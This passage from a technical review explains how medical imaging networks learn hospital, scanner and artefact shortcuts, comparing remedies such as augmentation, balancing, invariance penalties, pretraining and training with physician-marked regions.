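| Disease frequency | Pneumonia on 1.2% or 34.2% of X-rays | About the same | Odds wrong by a fixed factor | Rises with frequency |
| Patients and referral | Unstable inpatients or outpatients | Rises or falls | Often wrong for some groups | Follows frequency and severity |
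| Labelling | "Possible pneumonia" counts as positive | Changes on paper | Changes on paper | Rises with liberal labels |

In practice, these differences occur together. Many remedies nevertheless assume that the mix of images changes but the probability of disease for a given image stays the same, which Su and colleagues describe as covariate shift. A change in disease frequency or labelling breaks that assumption, so making two hospitals' images look alike can't be expected to correct for such a change.

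### A model that recognises only the hospital

Suppose a developer collects data on 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients from two hospitals. Hospital A supplies 900 of the sick patients and 100 of the healthy ones, and hospital B supplies the rest. A network that recognises only the hospital, and labels everyone from A sick and everyone from B healthy, is right for 900 sick and 900 healthy patients. Its accuracy is 90%, both in training and on a random held-out test, and its AUC is 0.90. Its accuracy falls to 50% on new data in which each hospital supplies half of the sick and half of the healthy patients, and to 10% if A supplies 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy.

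The network makes the same prediction for every patient at a given hospital, so its AUC at either hospital is 0.5. A developer can detect this without new data by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital.

Zech and colleagues' data was similar to this example. In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai collection, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases and the NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The table shows the AUC of the three networks the researchers trained.

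| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals did very well on the pooled test. Within each hospital, it was about as good as the network trained there alone, so most of the apparent gain came from telling the hospitals apart. It also had the highest AUC in Indiana, which suggests that the additional data helped somewhat. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% interval for that AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

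To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those patients between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
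| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly which hospital a patient came from predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the pooled test and the worse it did in Indiana. A developer who chose a network by its score on the usual held-out test would have picked the one that did worst at the new site.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It was helped by the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, which appear in a corner of the image. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Compression, processing and scanner settings probably all leave traces in the image.

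Training and testing at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one department's files had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only on viewing the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have used differences between the machines to help predict it.

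### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. This is the hospital example with 100% in place of 90%, so any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive images from publications and websites and negatives from the NIH's X-rays. Their networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia in Spain. The researchers expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish dataset, whose positives and negatives came from the same region, but networks trained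 on it also failed on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, over different periods, and these differences may have been enough to create shortcuts.

They checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap. It also remained when the positive test cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not fully explain the failure.

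To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but often also the left-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. Such maps only suggest what a model uses, so the researchers tested the suggestions by editing images. In one pair, swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

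Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut, and checked whether they could separate COVID-19 images from the rest. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the Spanish source of positive images that DeGrave and colleagues had used. The test can only rule out the kinds of shortcut that the networks were built to detect.

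### Signatures in newer scanners and models

Even scanners of the same model can produce images that a network can tell apart. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. They used two devices of the same model to image the calves of healthy volunteers and patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries. Correcting for broken sensors, noise patterns and differences in depth removed most of the visible differences between the devices' images, but a network still identified the device perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. On patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUC was still 0.98 when the network received all the laser wavelengths.

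Bender and colleagues then varied how strongly the device correlated with the disease in training. They measured this with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when device and disease are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one fully determines the other. With equal groups, the 90% hospital example has a phi of 0.8, and a split of 75% to 25% has a phi of 0.5. After training at a phi of 0.5, the network's specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the two devices and its sensitivity by 31 points. Its AUC dropped sharply when the researchers weakened or reversed the correlation at test time, while a network trained without the correlation kept a stable AUC. Bias was visible even at a phi of 0.25, or a split of about 63% to 37%, which a small study could easily produce by chance. The two devices were different versions of the same device model, so two identical machines may differ less. The disease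 was also much harder to recognise than the device, which makes a network more likely to rely on the device as a shortcut.

Foundation models have the same weakness, despite being larger and trained on more data. Developers first train these networks on a huge collection of images, usually without diagnoses, and then adapt them to many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models for microscope images of tissue. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from, as a centre's staining and scanning affect how its slides look. The study's robustness index compares how often the images a model places near each other share a tissue or cancer type with how often they share a centre. Tissue or cancer type outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly. When diagnostic models built on these networks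 misclassified an image, they tended to confuse it with images of another class from the same centre.

A model can encode the centre a slide came from without its diagnosis depending on it. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested for this dependence by correlating the centre with the label in training sets of whole tissue slides. As the correlation grew stronger, most models became less accurate, but on breast cancer slides the accuracy of CONCH and KEEP fell much less. Both had learned from images paired with text, a form of physician knowledge. Text alone does not explain the difference, however, because *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) found the weakest grouping by centre in KEEP and the strongest in PLIP, which also learned from images and text.

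Patients' characteristics can also act as shortcuts. In Bender and colleagues' data, about 65% of the people with artery disease were men, compared with 46% of the healthy volunteers, so a network that recognised only sex could be right about 60% of the time. The corrections that weakened the device signal made the signal for sex slightly stronger, though it was still weaker than the device signal. Such shortcuts are hard to notice because they often work at other hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals. If men are also sick more often there, a network that uses sex will appear to recognise the disease while giving physicians information they already have.

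### Two test designs

Zech and colleagues, using five training sets, and Bender and colleagues, using two devices, showed how to test whether a network will use a particular shortcut. In a planted-confound test, the researcher correlates the label with an irrelevant factor during training and reverses the correlation at test time. External validation instead tests a finished model on patients from an institution that supplied no training data.

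The planted-confound test can identify a cause. If the images come from the same hospitals and only the link between the planted factor and the diagnosis changes, that factor must explain the fall in accuracy. The test works with existing data and allows a fair comparison of training methods. The study of KnoBo, a model that diagnoses through named findings, used ten datasets of this kind. But the test covers only factors that someone thought of, and it gives little information about how often they occur in real data. A method that stays accurate when the link is completely reversed may also lose useful accuracy when the link is weak, so Bender and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of strengths. The test also evaluates a training method rather than the model a clinic will buy, since the researcher has to train a network on the altered data.

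External validation measures how well the finished model works on patients elsewhere, which is what a buyer wants to know. But because every difference is present at once, it can't show which one caused a failure. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) argue in *Augment like there's no tomorrow* that it can't establish robustness either, because a network that does well on several outside datasets may fail on the next. Time can matter as much as place. One model for stress ECGs (heart tracings taken during exercise) failed on later patients.

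A model can also pass external validation by using a shortcut that exists at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both of their datasets, so some of their networks' accuracy on external data may have come from positioning. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. A model that uses no shortcut can still fail external validation, because stricter labels or subtler cases at the new site can lower its AUC.

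A developer therefore needs the planted-confound test to help choose a training method and external validation to check the result, preferably at several hospitals with enough sick patients to give a narrow interval. Even with both tests, the developer still needs to check which parts of the image the model uses.

### Augmentation and image matching

The easiest remedy is to make the training images vary far more than those from any one hospital would. Pohjonen and colleagues' method, StrongAugment, applies between two and five random changes to each image, such as colour shifts, blurs, rotations and distortions. The researchers made the ranges of these changes as wide as possible and did not train any network to tune them. They used the method on tissue slides from prostate cancer patients in Helsinki and tested the networks on altured images, slides from other hospitals and clinical cases.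 StrongAugment's AUC was up to 50 percentage points higher than that of the standard augmentation methods, but the gain at a typical new hospital is likely to be smaller.

Augmentation can also target a known difference. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared methods for recognising dividing cells across five kinds of human and dog tumour, leaving one kind out of the training each time. The best method overall varied the colours of the tissue stain. It did worst on human neuroendocrine tumours, whose slides contained many more cells that only looked as if they were dividing, and changing the colours doesn't prepare a network for that difference.

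Another approach makes new images look more like the old ones. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) adjusted the brightness values of each mammogram to match a common pattern, using only the pixels inside the breast so that the black background did not distort the result. On two outside datasets, this led to significantly better classification of breast density than two more elaborate methods, one of which mixes the visual styles of different images inside the network. Bender and colleagues' corrections show a limit of matching, which is that a network can still distinguish the sources of images that look alike to a person.

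### More hospitals and balanced groups

There is good evidence for adding training data from more sites when the task involves no diagnosis that the model could confuse with the site. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, trained networks to reconstruct full MRI images from a quarter of the usual measurements. Networks trained on a mixture of scanners and body parts did at least as well on new kinds of scan as networks trained on the best single source. They also did no worse on familiar scans, even when one source was ten times larger than the other. With very long training, performance on familiar data kept rising slightly while performance on new data dropped sharply. A developer who uses only familiar validation data to decide when to stop training may therefore stop too late.

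In diagnosis, disease frequency also differs between hospitals. Pooling the NIH and Mount Sinai images gave Zech and colleagues' network more variety, but also a new shortcut, because it could use the hospital an image came from to help predict disease. The number of hospitals therefore matters less than whether they all supply sick and healthy patients in similar proportions.

Where the proportions differ, the developer can reweight the groups. In the hospital example, the 100 sick patients from B and the 100 healthy patients from A each count nine times in the loss. All four groups then have the same total weight, so predicting disease from the hospital alone is right for exactly half of the weight and no longer lowers the loss. But these 200 patients now carry half of the total weight, so a few wrong labels among them can seriously harm the model. The developer can instead balance the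 groups by discarding cases, but this leaves only 400 of the 2,000 patients.

Balancing worked in both experiments that varied how closely disease was tied to the hospital or device. Zech and colleagues' balanced network had nearly the same AUC on the pooled test (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732). Bender and colleagues' showed no significant difference between devices, although the test set was small and could have missed a moderate one. However, the developer has to know which factor to balance, and nobody at first suspected the inverted files from Mount Sinai's emergency department. Just Train Twice, a method that Bender and colleagues list for future work, doesn't require knowing the factor because it gives more weight to the cases that a first network got wrong. No reweighting helps when a group is empty, as when every COVID-19 image comes from one source and every negative image from another.

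### Special training objectives

Domain generalization methods try to prepare a network for sites whose data the developer does not have. Many change the loss so that the network prefers rules that work equally well at all the training hospitals. Variance risk extrapolation, or VREx, adds a penalty for unequal losses:

total = Σ Rₑ + λ · Var(Rₑ)

Here Rₑ is the average loss at hospital e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one network has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 at two hospitals and another has 0.45 at both. The first is better under ordinary training, because its losses sum to 0.8 rather than 0.9. With λ = 10, the variance of 0.04 raises the first network's total to 1.2, while the second's stays at 0.9, so the second is better under VREx. The rationale is that a rule that works much better at one hospital probably uses something peculiar to it. But one hospital may simply have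 harder cases, and then the penalty can reward a network for doing worse on the easy ones.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses a different penalty, which grows when multiplying all the network's scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss at a given hospital. This happens when the network is too confident or not confident enough at that hospital.

Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*, tested both methods on breast cancer detection. They trained models on five datasets from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus and tested them on patients from Egypt and Sweden. The table gives the AUC for an older network design (ResNet34) and a newer one (ConvNeXt-tiny).

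| Training method | Egypt, older | Egypt, newer | Sweden, older | Sweden, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, fully tuned | 0.740 | 0.832 | 0.664 | 0.727 |
| Plain training, IRM code with no penalty | 0.652 | 0.798 | 0.549 | 0.669 |
| VREx | 0.672 | 0.785 | 0.628 | 0.596 |
| IRM | 0.436 | 0.709 | 0.495 | 0.580 |

Fully tuned plain training performed best in every comparison, and changing to the newer design improved it more than either penalty did. Researchers often use a weaker baseline, shown in the second row, which runs the specialised method's code with the penalty switched off. A study that used this baseline could have reached a different conclusion, because VREx does better than it on both outside datasets with the older design. Vo and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the gaps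 between IRM and tuned plain training are large.

The Swedish results also show why accuracy is a poor measure for a rare disease. A model can reach high accuracy by calling nearly everyone healthy. The older network trained with IRM classified 99.0% of the Swedish images correctly, the highest accuracy of any method, but its AUC of 0.495 was no better than guessing.

Other studies have found some benefit. Yesil (2026), in *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy*, summarises a comparison of six methods in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine*. The best, called Fish, favours weight changes that lower the loss at several sites at once. Models trained with it graded prostate cancer on MRI from unfamiliar scanners with an average AUC of 0.678, significantly above the 0.613 of plain training. The gain seems real, but an AUC of 0.678 is too low for a model to grade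 cancers on its own. These methods appear to help sometimes, but a developer can't assume they will.

### Large-scale pretraining

Starting from a network trained on a very large collection helps, but the hospital a slide comes from still influences the model. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a comparison by Kömen and colleagues of 20 foundation models for tissue slides. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a later version of the robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the models' internal values for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy at other centres.

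Further training aimed at the problem gives better results. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained existing models to produce similar internal values for the same tissue under different stains and scanners. This raised every model's robustness index by 0.048 to 0.366, and most ended near 0.9. The models were tested on PathoROB, which covers 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). They became slightly worse at grouping images by class on one of its three datasets. The index measures how a model arranges images, so a higher score still needs to be confirmed by diagnoses at new hospitals.

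A fair test of a method that uses physicians' time compares it with a well-tuned network that already has these remedies: a good pretrained start, strong augmentation and training groups balanced as far as the data allow. A study that compares physician-marked images with a poorly tuned network can report a gain that stronger augmentation would have given without the physicians' time. Physician knowledge is most clearly useful where those remedies fail, as when every sick patient comes from one hospital. Reweighting then cannot separate the disease from the hospital, but a radiologist can still mark the lung as the relevant part of the image.

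## Training with regions that physicians mark

A region mask is an outline of the part of an image that should, or should not, determine the diagnosis. The computer stores it as a grid the size of the image, with a 1 for each pixel inside the outline and a 0 for each pixel outside. Most methods use masks only during training, so the finished model works on unmarked images and costs a clinic nothing extra to run.

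### What to ask physicians for

A developer can ask physicians to mark the region that matters or an artefact to ignore. Outlining the lungs guards against every shortcut elsewhere in the image, including those nobody has noticed, but the outline has to include everything a physician would use. Fluid around the lungs collects at their edge, where a tight outline can cut it off. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on whole chest X-rays and tested them on images that showed only the exact lung area. The AUC for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) was near 0.5 or below it, and recovered only when they widened the area considerably. The networks may have relied on real signs of disease at the edge of the lung or on shortcuts there. Marking an artefact such as a ruler avoids the risk of cutting off real signs but deals only with that artefact.

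A box is quicker to draw than an outline but also encloses healthy tissue. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) therefore penalised a network for relying on pixels outside the box without requiring it to use the whole box. They also kept separate boxes for each finding, because with shared boxes a network could diagnose an enlarged heart from a spot on the lung without penalty.

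If a radiologist needs half a minute to draw a box on an X-ray, marking 15,000 of them takes 125 hours. At three minutes for an exact outline, it takes 750. But not every image needs to be marked. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made tiny pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, and it always learned the one about the corner pixels. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, made it switch to the other rule. Fifty were enough when every training batch included marked pictures. Medical images are far more complicated, so training on them will probably take more marked examples. Segmentation software can outline an organ without a physician, and recordings of where radiologists look can also supply regions with less work.

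### Penalties on the wrong pixels

Ross and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for relying on pixels that someone had marked as irrelevant:

loss = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n is the number of images, k the number of possible diagnoses and d the number of pixels. The first term is the usual loss, where y is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the predicted probability. In the second term, A is 1 for a pixel marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is the rate at which the summed log probabilities would change if that pixel got brighter, and squaring it penalizes a change in either direction. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights.

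In a linear model with two diagnoses, the derivative in the second term for a pixel with weight w is (1 − 2p)w, where p is the predicted probability of disease. The term squares this derivative, so a marked pixel with a weight of 2 adds 2.56 to the sum when p is 0.9 and nothing when p is 0.5. The penalty therefore acts mainly on images with confident predictions.

Ross and colleagues penalised the irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding the relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the derivative for a relevant pixel should be. Validation scores are a poor guide for choosing λ₁ because a network that uses the shortcut can score higher. They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two loss terms are about equal in size. In their test on handwritten digits, the shade of a grey square in the corner revealed the digit during training but was random at test time. Accuracy was 55% without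 the penalty and about 96% with it, similar to that of a network trained on digits without squares.

GradMask, by Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, uses a mask m of the relevant region:

loss = classification loss + λ ‖ ∂|ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|/∂x · (1 − m) ‖₂

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are the network's scores for "sick" and "healthy" before it converts them to probabilities. The derivative measures how each pixel affects the gap between them, and the factor (1 − m) keeps only pixels outside the region. The Euclidean norm ‖·‖₂ combines these values into one number. A simpler version uses ŷ₁ alone, but it also penalises pixels that raise both scores equally and so don't change the diagnosis. In the linear model, the derivative is the same size as the weight for any value of p, so images with uncertain predictions count as much as those with confident ones.

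With 64 to 128 training images per task, GradMask slightly raised the average AUC from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans and from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreatic tumours. It lowered the AUC on brain tumours from 0.826 to 0.798.

ActDiff, short for activation difference, needs no attribution map:

loss = classification loss + λ ‖ o(x_masked) − o(x) ‖₂

For each image x, the program makes a copy, x_masked, and randomly shuffles the pixels outside the region the physician marked. The function o gives the network's internal values at a late layer. If shuffling the background changes these values, the network was using the background, and the loss rises. Shuffling the pixels differently each time destroys their pattern without adding a constant feature, such as a black border, that the network could use as a new shortcut.

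### Training on masked images

The simplest alternative leaves the loss unchanged and trains the network only on images with the background shuffled or blacked out. This prevents the network from learning a shortcut from the background, but the network isn't trained to ignore a real background. A developer can also mask the images in the clinic, but this requires a second network to find the region in each new image. The edge of a blacked-out area still reveals the shape of whatever it hides or surrounds.

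Masking can help when physicians know that the diagnosis depends on one small structure. For glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, Sourget and colleagues' networks had an AUC of 0.68 with whole retinal photographs and 0.78 when trained and tested on the optic disc alone. With the disc hidden, the AUC was 0.58. Keeping a rectangle around the disc gave an AUC of only 0.64, so the shape of the disc's outline may have contributed to the gain. The dataset was also small, with 1,345 photographs.

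### A direct comparison

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) is the key test of these methods. The researchers used a small, 18-layer network and a few thousand X-rays to run two experiments, each with a planted confound. In the first, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart in images from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. PadChest supplied 90% of the sick patients in training and 10% at test time. In the second, the network had to recognise pneumonia, which the researchers tied in the same way to the X-ray view, meaning whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. They also ran both experiments without the confound.

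The experiments also included an adversarial version of ActDiff, in which a second network is trained to detect from the first network's internal values whether the background was shuffled, and the first network is trained to prevent this. The table gives the average AUC over ten training runs.

| Method | Hospital tied to disease | Hospital not tied | View tied to disease | View not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
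| Plain training | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial version | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| "Right for the right reasons" penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing, which shows how heavily the network had come to rely on the view.

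Training with the marked regions helped only when there was a shortcut outside them. Without a shortcut, no method clearly beat plain training, and ActDiff did much worse, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.60 against 0.93 and 0.76 for plain training. Even with a shortcut, the gains in the hospital experiment were modest. The shortcut lowered the AUC of plain training by 0.23, and masking, the best method, recovered 0.07 of that, with results that varied widely between runs.

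The hospital experiment hid the edges of the image with a plain circular mask that no physician drew. It therefore shows what hiding the corners can do, which a developer can try for free before paying radiologists. Only the pneumonia experiment used regions that marked the disease, with boxes around it.

Viviano and colleagues suspected that ActDiff had done badly without a tie because their search for the best λ had not included small enough values, so they repeated it with values down to 10⁻¹⁶. In the hospital experiment without a tie, the AUC returned to 0.93, but only because the search selected the smallest value, which practically switched the penalty off. In the pneumonia experiment, the AUC stayed at 0.61 without a tie, with a λ of about 10⁻¹⁵, and was 0.71 with the tie, with a λ of about 10⁻¹². The researchers suggest that the penalty remains strong at such values because the boxes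 are small, but a penalty multiplied by a trillionth should hardly change the weights. Something else in the procedure, such as passing shuffled copies through the network or using a different learning rate, more likely caused much of both the gain and the loss, so the 0.68 is weak evidence for the penalty itself.

The poor results of the "right for the right reasons" penalty are also inconclusive. With both ties, the search selected the smallest λ allowed for this method, 0.0001, so the networks trained almost without the penalty.

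The results also depended on the validation data. Viviano and colleagues had tuned every method on images in which the tie was reversed, as it was in the test. They then used validation images with the same tie as the training images, as a random split would provide, and set λ to 1 because they couldn't tell from such images which value works. In the hospital experiment, masking still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for plain training. In the pneumonia experiment, every method scored below 0.5. A developer who wants to use marked regions therefore also needs some images from another source to tune the training.

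### Shortcuts inside the region

A mask can't remove a shortcut inside the marked region, because the penalties don't apply to any pixel there. Scanner texture is the most important example, since noise, sharpness and processing affect the lungs as much as the corners of the image.

Suppose that pixels vary independently and that one hospital's scanner makes every pixel brighter than another's by a fiftieth of the pixels' standard deviation. A network that averages all 50,176 pixels of an image can tell the two hospitals apart with about 99% accuracy. If a mask restricts it to the third of the image that contains the lungs, it is still right about 90% of the time, because averaging a third as many pixels increases the random variation in the average by only a factor of √3. Real pixels don't vary independently, so the exact figures would differ. But Bender and colleagues found that a patch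 covering 1% of an image was enough to identify the device, which suggests that the problem occurs in real images.

The effect can also spread beyond the mask. Image networks usually apply the same small filters at every position, so a filter that learns to detect scanner grain inside the lung also responds to it outside the lung. Viviano and colleagues think this is probably why their networks still used the background at test time.

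Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) found in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that diffuse and localized shortcuts appear differently in a network's layers. To counter these shortcuts, they train a "teacher" network on a small set of relevant data and use its intermediate layers to guide a second network as it learns from the large, biased dataset. The method doesn't require physicians to outline regions, but it does require suitable data for the teacher.

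### Penalising a known artefact

When the artefact is known, a developer can mark it instead of the disease. In a popular collection of skin photographs, about half of the benign images show a coloured patch next to the lesion, and none of the cancer images do. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to ignore the patches with a method called CDEP. CDEP splits the network's output into a part β that comes from the patch and a remainder, and adds the penalty λ|β| to the loss. The table gives averages over three runs. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number between 0 and 1.

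| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Plain, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| "Right for the right reasons" penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

CDEP did best, but leaving out the images with patches gave about half the gain. The comparison with the older penalty is not quite fair, because that method needs more than twice the usual memory and the researchers could not tune it fully. More importantly, neither test set contained a cancer with a patch beside it. This is the dangerous case, because a network that associates patches with benign lesions would miss the cancer. Pasting patches onto images of cancers would have tested this case directly.

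Software, not physicians, marked the patches by finding areas whose colour differed strongly from typical Caucasian skin. This took almost no manual work, but on darker skin the rule could mark the skin itself as an artefact.

Rieger and colleagues also tested a shortcut that can't be separated from the true sign by drawing an outline. They gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training and changed the colours at test time. With the older penalty, accuracy was 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. Accuracy reached 31% with CDEP, which here penalised the influence of single pixels so that the network had to use shapes.

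### Newer and larger tests

The strongest results for marked regions come from COVID-19 X-rays whose positive and negative images had different sources. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) used lung masks with a more elaborate attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output backwards, layer by layer, among the inputs that contributed to it. Each input's share is its relevance, and their method, ISNet, penalises relevance outside the lungs. They also added a background shape that matched the diagnosis in training, then changed which diagnosis it matched at test time. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) report the results without added shapes on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training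 data. The table gives average F1 across the classes.

| Method | New hospitals | Planted shape as in training | Planted shape with changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.546 | 0.775 | 0.195 |
| "Right for the right reasons" penalty | 0.550 | 0.464 | 0.426 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 0.466 | 0.410 | 0.219 |
| Lungs cut out, then classified | 0.645 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

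Grad-CAM is a common way of making coarse attribution maps from a network's late layers. ISNet did much better at new hospitals than plain training, and reweighting could not have achieved this result. ISNet also did better than erasing everything outside the lungs, which had left the network free to use the lung borders and the erased background. ISNet's inventors ran all these comparisons, so an independent test would be valuable. The older penalty did no better than plain training at the new hospitals. In a related test on photographs of dogs, training with this penalty lowered its loss by shrinking the derivatives everywhere instead of making the network focus on the animal.

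Studies from 2026 tested larger networks, but mostly on held-out images from the datasets used for training. Faruqui and Dubey trained four networks, three of them transformers (a newer design than the networks in Viviano and colleagues' study), on chest X-rays with radiologists' boxes for 14 findings. The share of the attribution map inside the correct boxes rose from 5–14% to 40–63%. F1 changed by −0.014 to +0.037, but they trained each version only once, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

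*Learning To Focus* (Hossain, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physician with a segmentation model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, such as "lungs". The penalty is max(0, A_bg − A_fg), where A_bg and A_fg are the average attribution outside and inside the outline. It is zero when the average inside is at least as high as the average outside, so the network can still use context. With one standard network, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.5% on skin lesions and from 81.5% to 87.5% on bone tumours. Training on masked images instead gave 76.9% and 85.1%. On chest X-rays, the method also made networks more resistant to blur, noise and changes in brightness and contrast.

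These gains look real, but some of the study's smaller differences are not reliable. On breast ultrasound, plain training reached 86.7% accuracy, and varying λ gave 85.7%, 86.7% or 87.8%. These are 84, 85 and 86 correct answers out of 98, so each differs from the next by one image. The segmentation model also fails on images with hair, ruler marks or low contrast, and the method assumes that a single nameable structure determines the diagnosis.

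Regions may be more useful when labelled images are very scarce. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes networks that learn from a handful of chest X-rays per diagnosis. Some versions trained with experts' regions reached 73% accuracy, while the best version without them reached 56%. With so few images, a network has little other information about which parts of the image matter. But the comparison doesn't test whether the advantage lasts at a new hospital.

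### Do better maps mean a better model?

Viviano and colleagues found no relationship on X-rays between how well a network's attribution map matched the mask and how well the network generalized, although many developers take a map that highlights the lungs as evidence that a model will work elsewhere. In their artificial pictures, networks with better maps did generalize better. They measured overlap as the area shared by map and mask divided by the combined area of the two, so 1 is a perfect match. In the hospital experiment, masking gave the best AUC, but its overlap was 0.38, slightly below the 0.40 of plain training. In the pneumonia experiment, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. GradMask had the best overlap in that experiment, 0.17, but was no better than guessing.

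Bassi and colleagues' results support a more favourable view. In their COVID-19 comparison, the only methods whose maps ignored the background, ISNet and classifying only the segmented lungs, also did best at new hospitals. The disagreement may arise because the shortcuts were in different places. A map that avoids the background is a good sign if the shortcuts are mostly there, but when scanner texture runs through the lungs, a network can recognise the scanner even if its map stays entirely within them. The kind of map may matter too, and Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that they used small samples and extreme shifts.

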